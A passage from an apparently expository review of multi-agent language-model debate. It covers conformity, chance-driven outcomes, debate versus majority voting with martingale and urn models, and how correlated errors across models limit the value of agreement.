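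They described each run by the share of responses so far that supported each option, and measured how widely the runs were spread. With two options, the spread is 0.5 if half the runs contain only "left" responses and half contain only "right", and 0 if every run has the same mix. A spread of 0 doesn't require agreement, because two agents that never give way also produce the same mix every time. The final spreads were:

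| Model | Two agents, two options | Two agents, three options | Three agents, three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.135 | 0.131 | 0.049 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.122 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.158 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.249 | 0.151 | 0.240 |

With two agents and two options, the spread fell during the debate for all four models. Some of this fall is automatic, because a running share becomes steadier as responses add up. But the spread stayed above 0.1 for all four models, whereas it would have fallen below that if every response had been an independent random choice. Individual runs must therefore have kept leaning toward different options. This pattern fits an arbitrary outcome, although the spread alone doesn't show how many runs favored each option.

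Chance can also affect a discussion when the sampling temperature is 0. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) studied committees of five agents that discussed policy questions for 20 rounds and chose among three options. They ran each committee about 20 times at temperature 0 through the developers' online services, where server load and other factors still cause small variations.

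Going by the growth rates that Shimao and colleagues report for a health policy scenario, the distance between runs grew about 1.5-fold from round 3 to round 20 when all five agents ran GPT-4.1 mini. It grew about 2.5-fold when these agents also had different roles, such as chair or defender of rights, and fivefold with no roles but five different models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Mixing models, which Okawa proposes as a protection against shared bias, could therefore leave more to chance.

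Shimao and colleagues then removed all randomness by running Qwen2.5 7B on their own hardware, where repeated runs produced identical text. They wrote 20 versions of each scenario that differed only in phrasing or formatting, and the committees often recommended different policies for different versions. When the agents judged the scenario once, without discussion, their decision often varied less between versions, so in those cases discussion had increased the effect of small differences in presentation.

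The agents' use of earlier arguments seems to contribute to the divergence. In online committees, shortening each agent's memory from 15 previous arguments to three slowed the divergence in all four scenarios tested.

*Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) looks for the points where such discussions diverge, again using a committee of five agents that the researchers could replay exactly. At some steps, two tokens have almost the same score, and a tiny change determines which one the model picks. The new word may alter a premise that another agent relies on, and eventually a vote, but not every such change affects the final decision.

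Without randomness, a discussion always reaches the same decision from the same text. But a different phrasing may lead to a different decision, so the result is still arbitrary for a user with no reason to prefer one phrasing to another. A check for chance should therefore also include rewordings that keep the same meaning.

Yang's results suggest that chance matters much less when current models exchange only numbers. Yang repeated the discussions of debatable claims five times, and the margins of error on how far groups moved from their starting average were all below one point. But Yang chose the starting views. If the agents had chosen their own, chance could have affected those views and, with a slope near 1, the final views too.

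### Which changes of mind are social?

Some of the changes agents make without outside influence are just inconsistency. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same 198 graduate-level science questions three times at temperature 0, two answers to the same question differed 22% of the time.

The request to revise also has its own effect. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again, and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. Many debates include an instruction to reconsider in every round.

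The five GPT-4o agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone and 47% when they could see one another's. In more than half of the changes made after seeing other answers, the same agent had also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 39%, the agent had kept its answer when alone and switched to another agent's answer only after seeing it, which is how Hao and colleagues define conformity. The 39% may overstate conformity, because an agent that kept its answer once might have changed it on a second attempt alone.

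Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the share of answers that agents changed alone from 39% to 47% on the science questions, but conformity stayed between 26% and 29%. This agrees with De Marzo and colleagues, who found that temperature hardly affected how strongly agents followed a majority. Seeing other answers can also make a model change its own less often. Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers alone, but only 48% when it saw what the others had chosen.

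Much of what remains may be a response to text rather than to other agents. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a wrong answer inserted into the prompt without a speaker changed the model's answer in 91.6% of cases, compared with 51.3% when one named speaker gave it. The difference was smaller when the wrong answer was repeated six times without a speaker (74.7%) or given by six speakers (62.7%). Yang also found that a number with no source moved DeepSeek and Claude about as much as a neighbor's opinion did.

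Seeing other agents' answers can sway a group even if nobody has argued for those answers. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) examined panels of seven AI judges that saw one another's verdicts. It reports that 96% of the changes after one round of debate went toward the majority the judges were shown, and that every judge changed its verdict at least as often when the other verdicts were fake as when they were real. An early majority therefore tends to win, whether it arose from evidence, a shared leaning or luck.

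Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, found that outcomes also depended on the starting views in GPT-3.5, an older model. Groups of five agents with different national identities mostly decided in line with the opinions they had given privately beforehand, and the agent that spoke first had more influence than the others. But about 16% of the opinions agents gave privately after a debate had appeared neither in their first answers nor in the debate, so some opinions still changed at random after it ended.

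Conformity also depends on what the others propose. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it covers conformed readily to answers close to their own but hardly at all to distant ones. The agents with bounded confidence in the editing model behaved in much the same way. A group might therefore move a long way in small steps, each plausible to its agents. The paper also reports that ten other participants often had no more effect than five.

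How often a model follows the group rather than its own view also depends on the subject. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro conformed in 79% of cases overall, Llama 3.3 70B in 92% and the less capable GPT-4o-mini in 64%. Every model conformed more than 84% of the time on social and workplace scenarios, but the rates on education ranged from 49% to 99%.

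## Does debate bring models closer to the right answer?

Agents that copy one another can still become more accurate, provided that right answers spread more easily than wrong ones. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, reported that debate has this effect. In most of their experiments, three copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo answered a question and debated it for two rounds:

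| Task | One agent | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0% | not tested | 73.8% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9% | not tested | 71.1% |

Some debates produced a correct answer that neither model had given at first, so a vote on their first answers could not have found it. In one problem, Carla downloads a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. After 40% of the file, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and the download starts again from the beginning. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes, and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's reply, ChatGPT added the 40 minutes before the restart, the 20 for the restart and the 100 for the full download to get the correct total of 160.

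The evidence that debate improves factual accuracy is weaker than the evidence for mathematics, because Du and colleagues did not compare debate with a vote on the factual tasks. They argued that individual responses were hard to compare, which is true of biographies. But the exam questions were multiple choice, and a vote might have produced some of the same gain. The mathematics results come from 100 questions per task, too few to be sure of a four-point lead on GSM8K. Du and colleagues also noted that agents usually converged on one answer and confidently affirmed it even when it was wrong.

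### Separating the vote from the discussion

Choi and colleagues measured what discussion adds to a vote. They compared the majority vote of five agents with the most common answer after a debate. These are the results for two-round debates in which every agent saw all the others' answers:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, debate | Qwen2.5-7B, vote | Llama 3.1 8B, debate | Llama 3.1 8B, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
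| Arithmetic | 76.0% | 99.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 88.7% | 94.0% | 79.3% | 87.3% |
| Professional medicine | 80.5% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 82.0% |
| Formal logic | 55.6% | 54.0% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
| Sentence completion | 80.3% | 80.3% | 67.7% | 69.3% |
| Common sense | 85.7% | 83.0% | 72.7% | 78.0% |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 49.7% | 48.7% | 52.3% | 49.7% |
| Average | 73.8% | 76.9% | 69.3% | 72.4% |

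A single Qwen agent averaged 72.1% and a single Llama agent 62.0%, so debate and the vote both improved on one agent, but the vote helped more. Longer debates did worse, averaging 70.5% for Qwen and 67.6% for Llama after five rounds.

Qwen's overall deficit comes entirely from the two mathematics benchmarks. On the other five, its debates averaged 70.3% and its votes 69.1%. In arithmetic, a single agent working alone was right 81.4% of the time, but the five agents averaged 54.0% in the first round of debate. The longer prompts or the limit of 512 tokens per response may have contributed to this drop.

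In medicine, Qwen's two-round debates beat the vote by three questions out of 272. When the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the lead grew to five questions. With Llama, the vote beat every version of debate in medicine.

For larger models, voting and debate were about equally accurate. With Qwen2.5-32B, voting scored 94.3% on GSM8K and two-round debate scored 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, the two methods' scores differed by no more than one percentage point on any of four benchmarks.

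How researchers extract the answers can change whether debate or voting scores higher. Choi and colleagues told agents to end each response with the answer in a fixed format, and voting then beat two-round debate on GSM8K, 94.0% to 88.7%. When they instead used the extraction method from Du and colleagues, debate won, 75.3% to 67.0%. That method sometimes marks a correct response as wrong because it can't find the answer in the text. Some of debate's early advantage may therefore have come from agents writing their answers in a form that was easier to extract.

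### Why exchanging answers is neutral on average

To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues describe each agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one gives the right answer with probability 0.6. After each round, it adds one count for every answer it sees, including its own. If five agents give four right answers and one wrong one, this agent's counts become 7 and 3, and its probability of giving the right answer rises to 0.7.

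On average, however, this rule leaves the belief where it was. Let a be an agent's count for the right answer, S the sum of all its counts, and p = a/S its belief in the right answer. The agent sees n answers, of which c are right, so its next belief is

p′ = (a + c)/(S + n)

If the agents that gave those answers have an average belief of p, the expected value of c is pn. Since a = pS, the expected next belief is

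E[p′] = (pS + pn)/(S + n) = p

Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. Beliefs can rise or fall in any one debate, but debate doesn't make them more accurate on average. The rule gives a right answer the same weight as a wrong one, so right answers have no advantage in spreading.

The proof requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it sees, including itself. Identical agents that all see one another meet this condition, because they start with the same counts and add the same answers. In a ring or a line, agents see different answers and their beliefs diverge, so the condition can fail.

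The measured accuracy of individual agents stayed mostly flat, as the theory predicts. From the first round of debate to the fifth, Qwen agents stayed at about 80% in medicine but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% in formal logic. These figures start at the first round of debate, so they leave out the sharp fall in arithmetic accuracy between answering alone and debating.

### A single discussion as draws from an urn

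A simplified version in which agents answer one at a time shows what can happen in a single run. It works like a Pólya urn, a standard example in probability theory. The urn starts with three white balls for the right answer and two black balls for the wrong one. Each agent draws a ball at random, gives the answer it represents, and puts the ball back with another of the same color.

The shared belief in the right answer rises from 3/5 to 4/6 if the first agent is right and falls to 3/6 if it is wrong. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 3/5. Each later answer changes the belief less, just as adding one ball barely changes the proportions in an urn of 500. The belief therefore settles at a value that depends largely on the early answers.

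Over many runs, the final level x follows the probability density 12x²(1 − x). The probability that it lies above one half is

∫ 12x²(1 − x) dx from 1/2 to 1 = 11/16

or about 69%. In the other 5/16 of runs, the agents end up giving the wrong answer more often than the right one, although they all started out favoring the right one.

The same agents would reach the right answer much more often by voting without discussion. If 101 agents each have a 0.6 probability of being right and answer independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time, because their errors mostly cancel out. In the urn, an early error influences every agent that answers later.

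The difference is smaller for five agents that all answer at once, as in the debates by Choi and colleagues. With the same starting counts, the vote would be right 68.3% of the time before any discussion and 66.7% after one round. Each agent would still be right 60% of the time, but the agents would be wrong together more often.

Discussion does better than voting when the agents lean toward the wrong answer. With two white balls and three black ones, a vote of 101 agents would be right only about 2% of the time, whereas the urn would end up with mostly white balls, the right answer, in about 31% of runs. Discussion would do better only because luck sometimes overrides the agents' leaning. A comparison of debate and voting can therefore depend on how many questions in a benchmark the model tends to get wrong.

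Chance matters less when agents hold firmer beliefs. With 30 white balls and 20 black ones, the expected belief is still 0.6, but the final belief is above one half in about 92% of runs. This may help explain why Du and colleagues got better answers with prompts that made agents more stubborn.

In the urn model, agents come to share a belief but don't always give the same answer. If their belief in the right answer settles at 0.7, they still give a wrong answer 30% of the time. Debates between language models usually end much closer to full agreement, so the agents must be doing more than adding up answers.

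Agents can become unanimous without becoming more accurate on average. Suppose that in every round, each agent copies the previous answer of an agent chosen at random. The expected number of right answers stays the same, but the group eventually agrees. A group that starts with three right answers out of five would agree on the right answer in 60% of runs. If all the agents adopted the majority's answer instead, the group would always settle on the answer that won the initial vote.

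### A proof that debate can beat the vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, present a theorem that seems to contradict this one. Under their theorem, a debate is more accurate than the initial majority vote. They assume that an agent answers according to one of several possible interpretations of a question, called latent concepts. If the question is whether 91 is prime, one concept might be "look for divisors" and another "numbers like this are usually prime".

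After each round, the agent updates its belief in each concept using Bayes' rule. It multiplies its previous belief by the probabilities of the question and of each response under that concept.

Suppose that after reading the question, an agent has a 20% belief in the divisor concept, or odds of 1 to 4. It then reads two responses that simply call 91 prime, each three times as likely under the other concept. A third response includes the factorization 7 × 13 = 91, which is 60 times as likely under the divisor concept. The odds become 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 60 = 5/3, so the belief rises to 62.5%. In the count model, the same responses would add two counts for the wrong answer and one for the right answer.

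The two theorems therefore rest on different assumptions about how agents use what they read. In the count model, agents register only the answers and weigh them equally. In the model by Hu and colleagues, a good argument can outweigh several bad ones. Their theorem also assumes that at least one initial response fits the correct concept better than any other, and that responses are independent of one another once the concept is fixed.

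Assuming that at least one initial answer is right makes debate look better, even if agents can't recognize good arguments. In the count model, suppose five agents each start with a count of 1 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one. On questions that at least one agent initially answers correctly, their expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.20 to about 0.25 after one round. On questions that no agent answers correctly, it falls to 0.10. The average over all questions stays at 0.20, but a theorem that covers only questions with a right initial answer would show an improvement.

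The assumption of independence is also doubtful once agents have read one another's responses. If two agents repeat a third agent's argument, the others will count it as three pieces of evidence. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying and shared biases can violate this assumption.

The proof also has a gap. One step is meant to show that the agents' average accuracy rises in every round. The proof then treats the initial vote as about as accurate as the average agent, with an error that becomes negligible in large groups. But a vote can be much more accurate than the average voter. For 101 agents that are each right 60% of the time, the difference is 38 percentage points, and it grows with the size of the group. To beat the vote, debate would have to raise the agents' average accuracy by more than this difference, which the proof doesn't establish.

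In experiments by Hu and colleagues, groups of seven agents debated for up to ten rounds in 22 combinations of model and benchmark. Debate beat the vote in 15, tied in one and lost in six, but most of the gains were smaller than the margins of error. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on all six benchmarks, rising from 77.8% to 81.8% on one that tested judging which response better followed an instruction. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% in judging whether statements about sports were plausible. On one benchmark, the groups tended to end with either all seven agents right or all seven wrong.

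In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) reconcile the theorems by applying them to different situations. In their account, debate is neutral when similar agents exchange answers on equal terms, and it corrects errors when a particularly informative response has more influence. Which situation applies depends on whether the agents can recognize an informative response.

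### What debate recovers and what it spoils

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out how well agents must check answers for their belief in the right one to rise. They extend the count model by giving each answer extra weight, which represents what an agent learns by checking it. An agent's belief in the right answer rises only if that answer's share of the extra weight exceeds the agent's current belief in it. An agent with a belief of 0.6 in the right answer must give it more than 60% of the extra weight. If the agent splits the weight evenly, checking lowers that belief. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's private critique to the count model and reaches a similar condition.

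Zhao and colleagues also divide the difference between debate and voting into three parts:

gain = recovered answers + newly correct answers − damaged answers

A recovered answer is a correct answer that a minority of agents gave at first and the group adopted after debate. A newly correct answer is one that no agent gave at first, such as the 160 minutes for Carla's download. A damaged answer is one that was correct in the vote but wrong after debate.

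Suppose the vote is right on 70 questions out of 100. At least one agent is right on 18 of the others, and no agent is right on the remaining 12. If debate corrects 9 of the 18 and 1 of the 12 but changes 5 of the 70 from right to wrong, accuracy rises by 5 points. If it changed 12 of the 70 from right to wrong, accuracy would fall by 2 points despite the same corrections.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, found that debate brought larger gains when the agents' first answers varied more. They also found that debate helped more on harder benchmarks, where answers varied more.

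Instructions alone do not easily stop agents from abandoning right answers during debate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* describes a test in which agents were told they would receive a payoff only for correct answers. This did not significantly reduce how often they switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and in many cases they switched more often.

Zhao and colleagues found that debate improved accuracy for Qwen3-4B but not for the older Qwen2.5-3B. The martingale theory predicts no improvement. On eight tests with the same computing budget, Qwen3-4B averaged 71.6% when 20 independent answers were put to a vote and 74.8% when four agents debated. Most of this lead came from 60 questions about morality, on which voting scored 30% and debate 50%. On the other seven tests, voting averaged 77.5% and debate 78.3%.

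### Comparisons at equal cost

Debate uses more computation than a single round of answers, so a fair comparison gives voting the same amount of computation as debate. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Who Convinced Whom?* with three small models: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 4 E4B. Their benchmark has 2,400 questions on knowledge, values and safety. On the multiple-choice questions with a known answer, debate beat voting by about one percentage point for two models. The gain for the third was smaller and could be due to chance.

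Debate also made agreement a less reliable sign of a correct answer. Groups that debated were unanimously wrong more often than groups whose agents reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model. In longer debates, the agents' errors coincided so often that three agents' answers gave little more information than one independent answer.

Agents in these debates did respond to arguments. Batra and colleagues removed either the reasoning or the final answer from the messages and found that the reasoning generally had more influence, although the effects differed between models. This is evidence that agents don't only count answers. But a persuasive argument can be wrong, and agents may accept it without checking it carefully. In Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the answers that changed in a debate were settled before the agent wrote any reasoning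 of its own, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered alone.

Other comparisons from 2026 also show little or no benefit on average:

- *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compares debate with voting at 980 settings with equal token budgets. Voting did at least as well at 93% of them, and debate was significantly better at only 0.5%. The gap was largest when tokens were scarce, because reading other agents' responses leaves fewer tokens for reasoning.
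- *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate was only slightly ahead of voting on average, because its gains on some questions mostly canceled out its losses on others.
- *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate with agents that revise their own answers in isolation. On a hard version of GSM8K, agents running Ministral-3-8B scored 48.3% when they revised alone and 20.7% when they debated, which was below the 24.7% for a single first answer.

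### Agreement or a vote at the end

Debates also differ in how they settle on a final answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven rules for doing this, using three agents with different expert roles. Under the consensus rules, agents talk until enough of them accept one solution, as in joint drafting. Under the voting rules, they discuss the question for three rounds and then vote on the solutions. By then the agents have already influenced one another, unlike in the independent vote in the earlier comparisons.

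The average scores for Llama 3 8B were:

| Test | Voting after discussion | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Multistep reasoning (StrategyQA) | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. They suggest that consensus catches factual errors because several agents must accept the same statement, while voting lets agents explore several lines of reasoning. But voting's advantage in reasoning comes from only two of the three tests. On the third, which tested reading comprehension, consensus was better at recognizing questions that the text didn't answer.

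The voting averages leave out approval voting, in which an agent can support any number of solutions. Agents often approved all of them, and 59% of these discussions ended without a decision.

Agents also talked for fewer rounds under consensus (1.42 on average) than under voting (3.38), so the scores may partly reflect the length of the discussion. In a separate test on StrategyQA, more rounds before the vote slightly lowered accuracy, while more agents slightly raised it.

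Whether consensus or voting works better may also depend on model size. In legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) reports that consensus generally beat voting for models with at least 30 billion parameters, while voting was significantly better for models with about 8 billion. The paper's explanation is that larger models find and correct errors in one another's arguments, while smaller ones tend to adopt the first or dominant line of reasoning.

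Free text has no fixed list of answers to count. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that the martingale theorem therefore doesn't apply to creative writing, so debate could improve its quality. Choi and colleagues had agents debate summaries of 30 news articles and scored the summaries by how many words they shared with a reference summary. The scores hardly changed over three rounds, but word overlap is a poor measure of accuracy. They also couldn't compare the debates with a majority vote, because independently written summaries rarely match.

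## Does shared training make agreement worth less?

The editing model spreads its agents' first opinions evenly over the whole scale. Language models in a group rarely start that far apart, because copies of one model had the same training and models from different companies were trained on overlapping text.

Suppose ten agents in the editing model all start between 0.65 and 0.75, and one of them writes the first version of the product. The range of positions can't widen, so every run ends between 0.65 and 0.75, whoever edits first. Agreement is therefore much more repeatable and less arbitrary than in the original model. But it is weaker evidence that the answer is true, because agents that learned the same mistake will all make it.

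### The jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed why a majority can be more reliable than its members. Suppose voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists these assumptions and notes that correlated errors can weaken or reverse the majority's advantage.

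The table is for nine agents that are each right 80% of the time. In the first column, their errors are independent. In the second, all nine give the same answer on 60% of questions, and that answer is right 80% of the time. They answer the remaining questions independently.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 98.0% | 87.2% |
| All nine agree | 13.4% | 65.4% |
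| The answer is right when all nine agree | over 99.99% | 81.6% |

The agents with shared errors are unanimous nearly five times as often, but their unanimous answers are hardly more reliable than one agent's. Adding agents can't raise the majority's accuracy above 88%, because the whole group makes the same mistake on 12% of questions.

Independent agents should disagree quite often. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but at least two advisers dissent in about 61%. If a group of imperfect agents almost never splits, either the questions are easy or the agents make the same errors.

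### Why copies make the same mistakes

Copies of a model sample their answers separately, so without discussion their errors on any one question are independent. Their errors are still correlated across questions, because the same questions are hard for all the copies.

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on 80 questions and 20% of the time on another 20. One copy gets 80 of the 100 right on average. A vote among very many copies gets almost all of the first 80 right and almost all of the other 20 wrong, because each copy usually picks the wrong answer on those. The vote therefore also scores about 80.

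*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in rough numerical estimates by small models. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. Almost no correlation remained once the researchers subtracted the model's average error on each question.

A simple formula, which *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies to competition mathematics, converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent votes:

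N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here N is the number of answers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight answers count as 2.6 independent ones. In the estimation tests, answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 of them counted as only 1.65. By the same formula, 30 answers from one model would count as 1.1. The count never exceeds 1/ρ, no matter how many answers are added.

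Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. They assume that each vote depends on a hidden score, part of which is common to all the agents, and estimate the correlation ρ between these scores. If each agent is right with probability p, the error that remains in an infinitely large majority is

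Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Pairs of open models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. At that level, agents that are each wrong 20% of the time would still be wrong 14% of the time as an infinitely large majority.

When Li and Hai sampled one model repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, the median correlation was 1.00, and a vote of three samples was hardly better than a single sample. Because the samples share the same training, a second one nearly repeats the first. This makes the result stable but adds almost no information.

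### How much do different models overlap?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted only the questions that both got wrong, because two good models will often agree on right answers.

| Leaderboard | Models | Pairs choosing the same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
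|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this overlap probably arises because certain wrong options are more tempting than others, and those options could mislead people too. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer raised the overlap by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different developers and architectures.

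Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Goel and colleagues measured how much more often two models agree than would be expected by chance, given their accuracy. If two models would agree 70% of the time by chance and actually agree 85% of the time, their similarity is 0.5. The measure uses the probabilities that models give to each option, and it counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the increase.

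Later measurements suggest that a panel of models from different companies is still worth only a few independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Errors were only slightly more similar between models from the same company than between models from different companies. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the correlation rose to 0.46.

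Kohli treated the most common answer among 100 people as correct, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models' answers counted as only 2.7 votes. People also share errors, but less so. Across this task and two similar ones, ten people's answers counted as 4.0 to 5.8 votes, while the nine models' counted as 2.2 to 2.5.

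In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimated that ten AI judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones. They found stronger dependence among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Shared errors like these limit how much Okawa's mixed groups could gain from variety.

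Overlap is harder to measure in free text. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses. When the models wrote a metaphor about time, most compared time to a river.

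Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are a poor baseline, because two responses to the same prompt look similar even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold for strong similarity. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. In a new test of 15 models from three companies, 80.5% of the metaphors for time included a river, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics. Neither study collected human responses, so neither can show whether people's responses would be more varied.

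### Debate with a shared misconception

Shared errors would matter less if discussion exposed them. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, give theoretical reasons to expect that it often won't. They use latent concepts, as Hu and colleagues do, and assume that the question and the other agents' responses influence which concept an agent infers but have no further effect on its answer. An agent's belief in a concept θ is then proportional to

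P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ)

where x is the question and z₁ to zₙ are the responses the agent reads. The question enters the formula once, while every response adds another factor.

In the example of 91, suppose an agent starts with 4-to-1 odds in favor of looking for divisors over assuming that such numbers are prime. It then reads several responses that call 91 prime, each twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one. Two such responses bring the odds to 1 to 1, and five bring them to 1 to 8, even if all five come from copies of one model making the same mistake.

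Estornell and Liu derive three results from this model:

- As the number of similar responses grows, the concept behind them determines the agent's next answer, and the question and any minority views lose their influence.
- If all the agents are copies of one model, the chance that the most likely concept changes between rounds approaches zero as the group grows.
- The more agents share a misconception, the lower the group's expected accuracy at the end. A misconception here means that a wrong concept seems to fit more than half of the relevant questions better than the right one.

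The proof for copies shows that they all infer the same concept within a round, but it omits the step to the next round. That step holds if each concept leads to recognizably different responses. The results for copies and for similar responses are also about very large groups, so a group of five or six models could still change its answer.

In experiments with GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, Estornell and Liu showed a model 11 responses and varied how many gave a randomly chosen answer. The more often that answer appeared, the more likely the model was to repeat it. On three of the four sets of questions, debate also helped less when the first responses were similar. The exception was arithmetic, where the similarity measure works poorly because it gives most calculations similar scores. These experiments support the idea that agents tend to adopt the majority's answer, but they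 don't directly test the theorem about misconceptions.

Following the majority isn't always harmful. In 15 of 16 comparisons, six copies of a model were more accurate after a standard debate than a single copy. Mixed groups, with three copies of each of two models, scored below the better of the two single-model groups in all 12 comparisons, though some of the differences were small. A weaker model makes more errors, even though they may differ from the stronger model's.

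### What survives a chain of learners

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied people who each learn a language from the person before them. Each learner sees some data, forms a hypothesis about the language and produces new data for the next learner. All the learners have the same prior, meaning the probability they give each hypothesis before they see any data. Each learner updates this prior by Bayes' rule and then picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities.

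Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of a learner holding a hypothesis approaches its prior probability, whatever the first data were. In an invented example, the prior gives hypothesis A 70% and hypothesis B 30%. Each learner passes on one message, which matches its own hypothesis 90% of the time. A learner that receives "A" then holds A with a probability of 95%, and one that receives "B" holds A with a probability of 21%. The table shows how likely later learners are to hold A:

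| Steps after the first learner | First learner held A | First learner held B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 28% |
| 2 | 81% | 45% |
| 5 | 72% | 65% |
| 10 | 70% | 70% |

The first learner's data enter the chain once, but the prior influences every step. Once the learners' hypotheses follow the prior, they continue to do so, because

Σ_d P(h | d) P(d) = P(h)

A learner's prior equals the average of its beliefs after each possible message d, weighted by how often it expects that message.

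After many steps, about 70% of chains are at A and 30% at B, and any of them may still switch. The first learner's evidence no longer affects the result, and it wouldn't with a prior of 50%, which would make the result look arbitrary over repeated runs, or a prior of 99%, which would make it look driven by bias.

In a debate, every prompt usually repeats the question, so all the agents receive any evidence it contains. The equivalent of the prior is then the model's own answer to that question, and the chain would lose only information that a single agent had.

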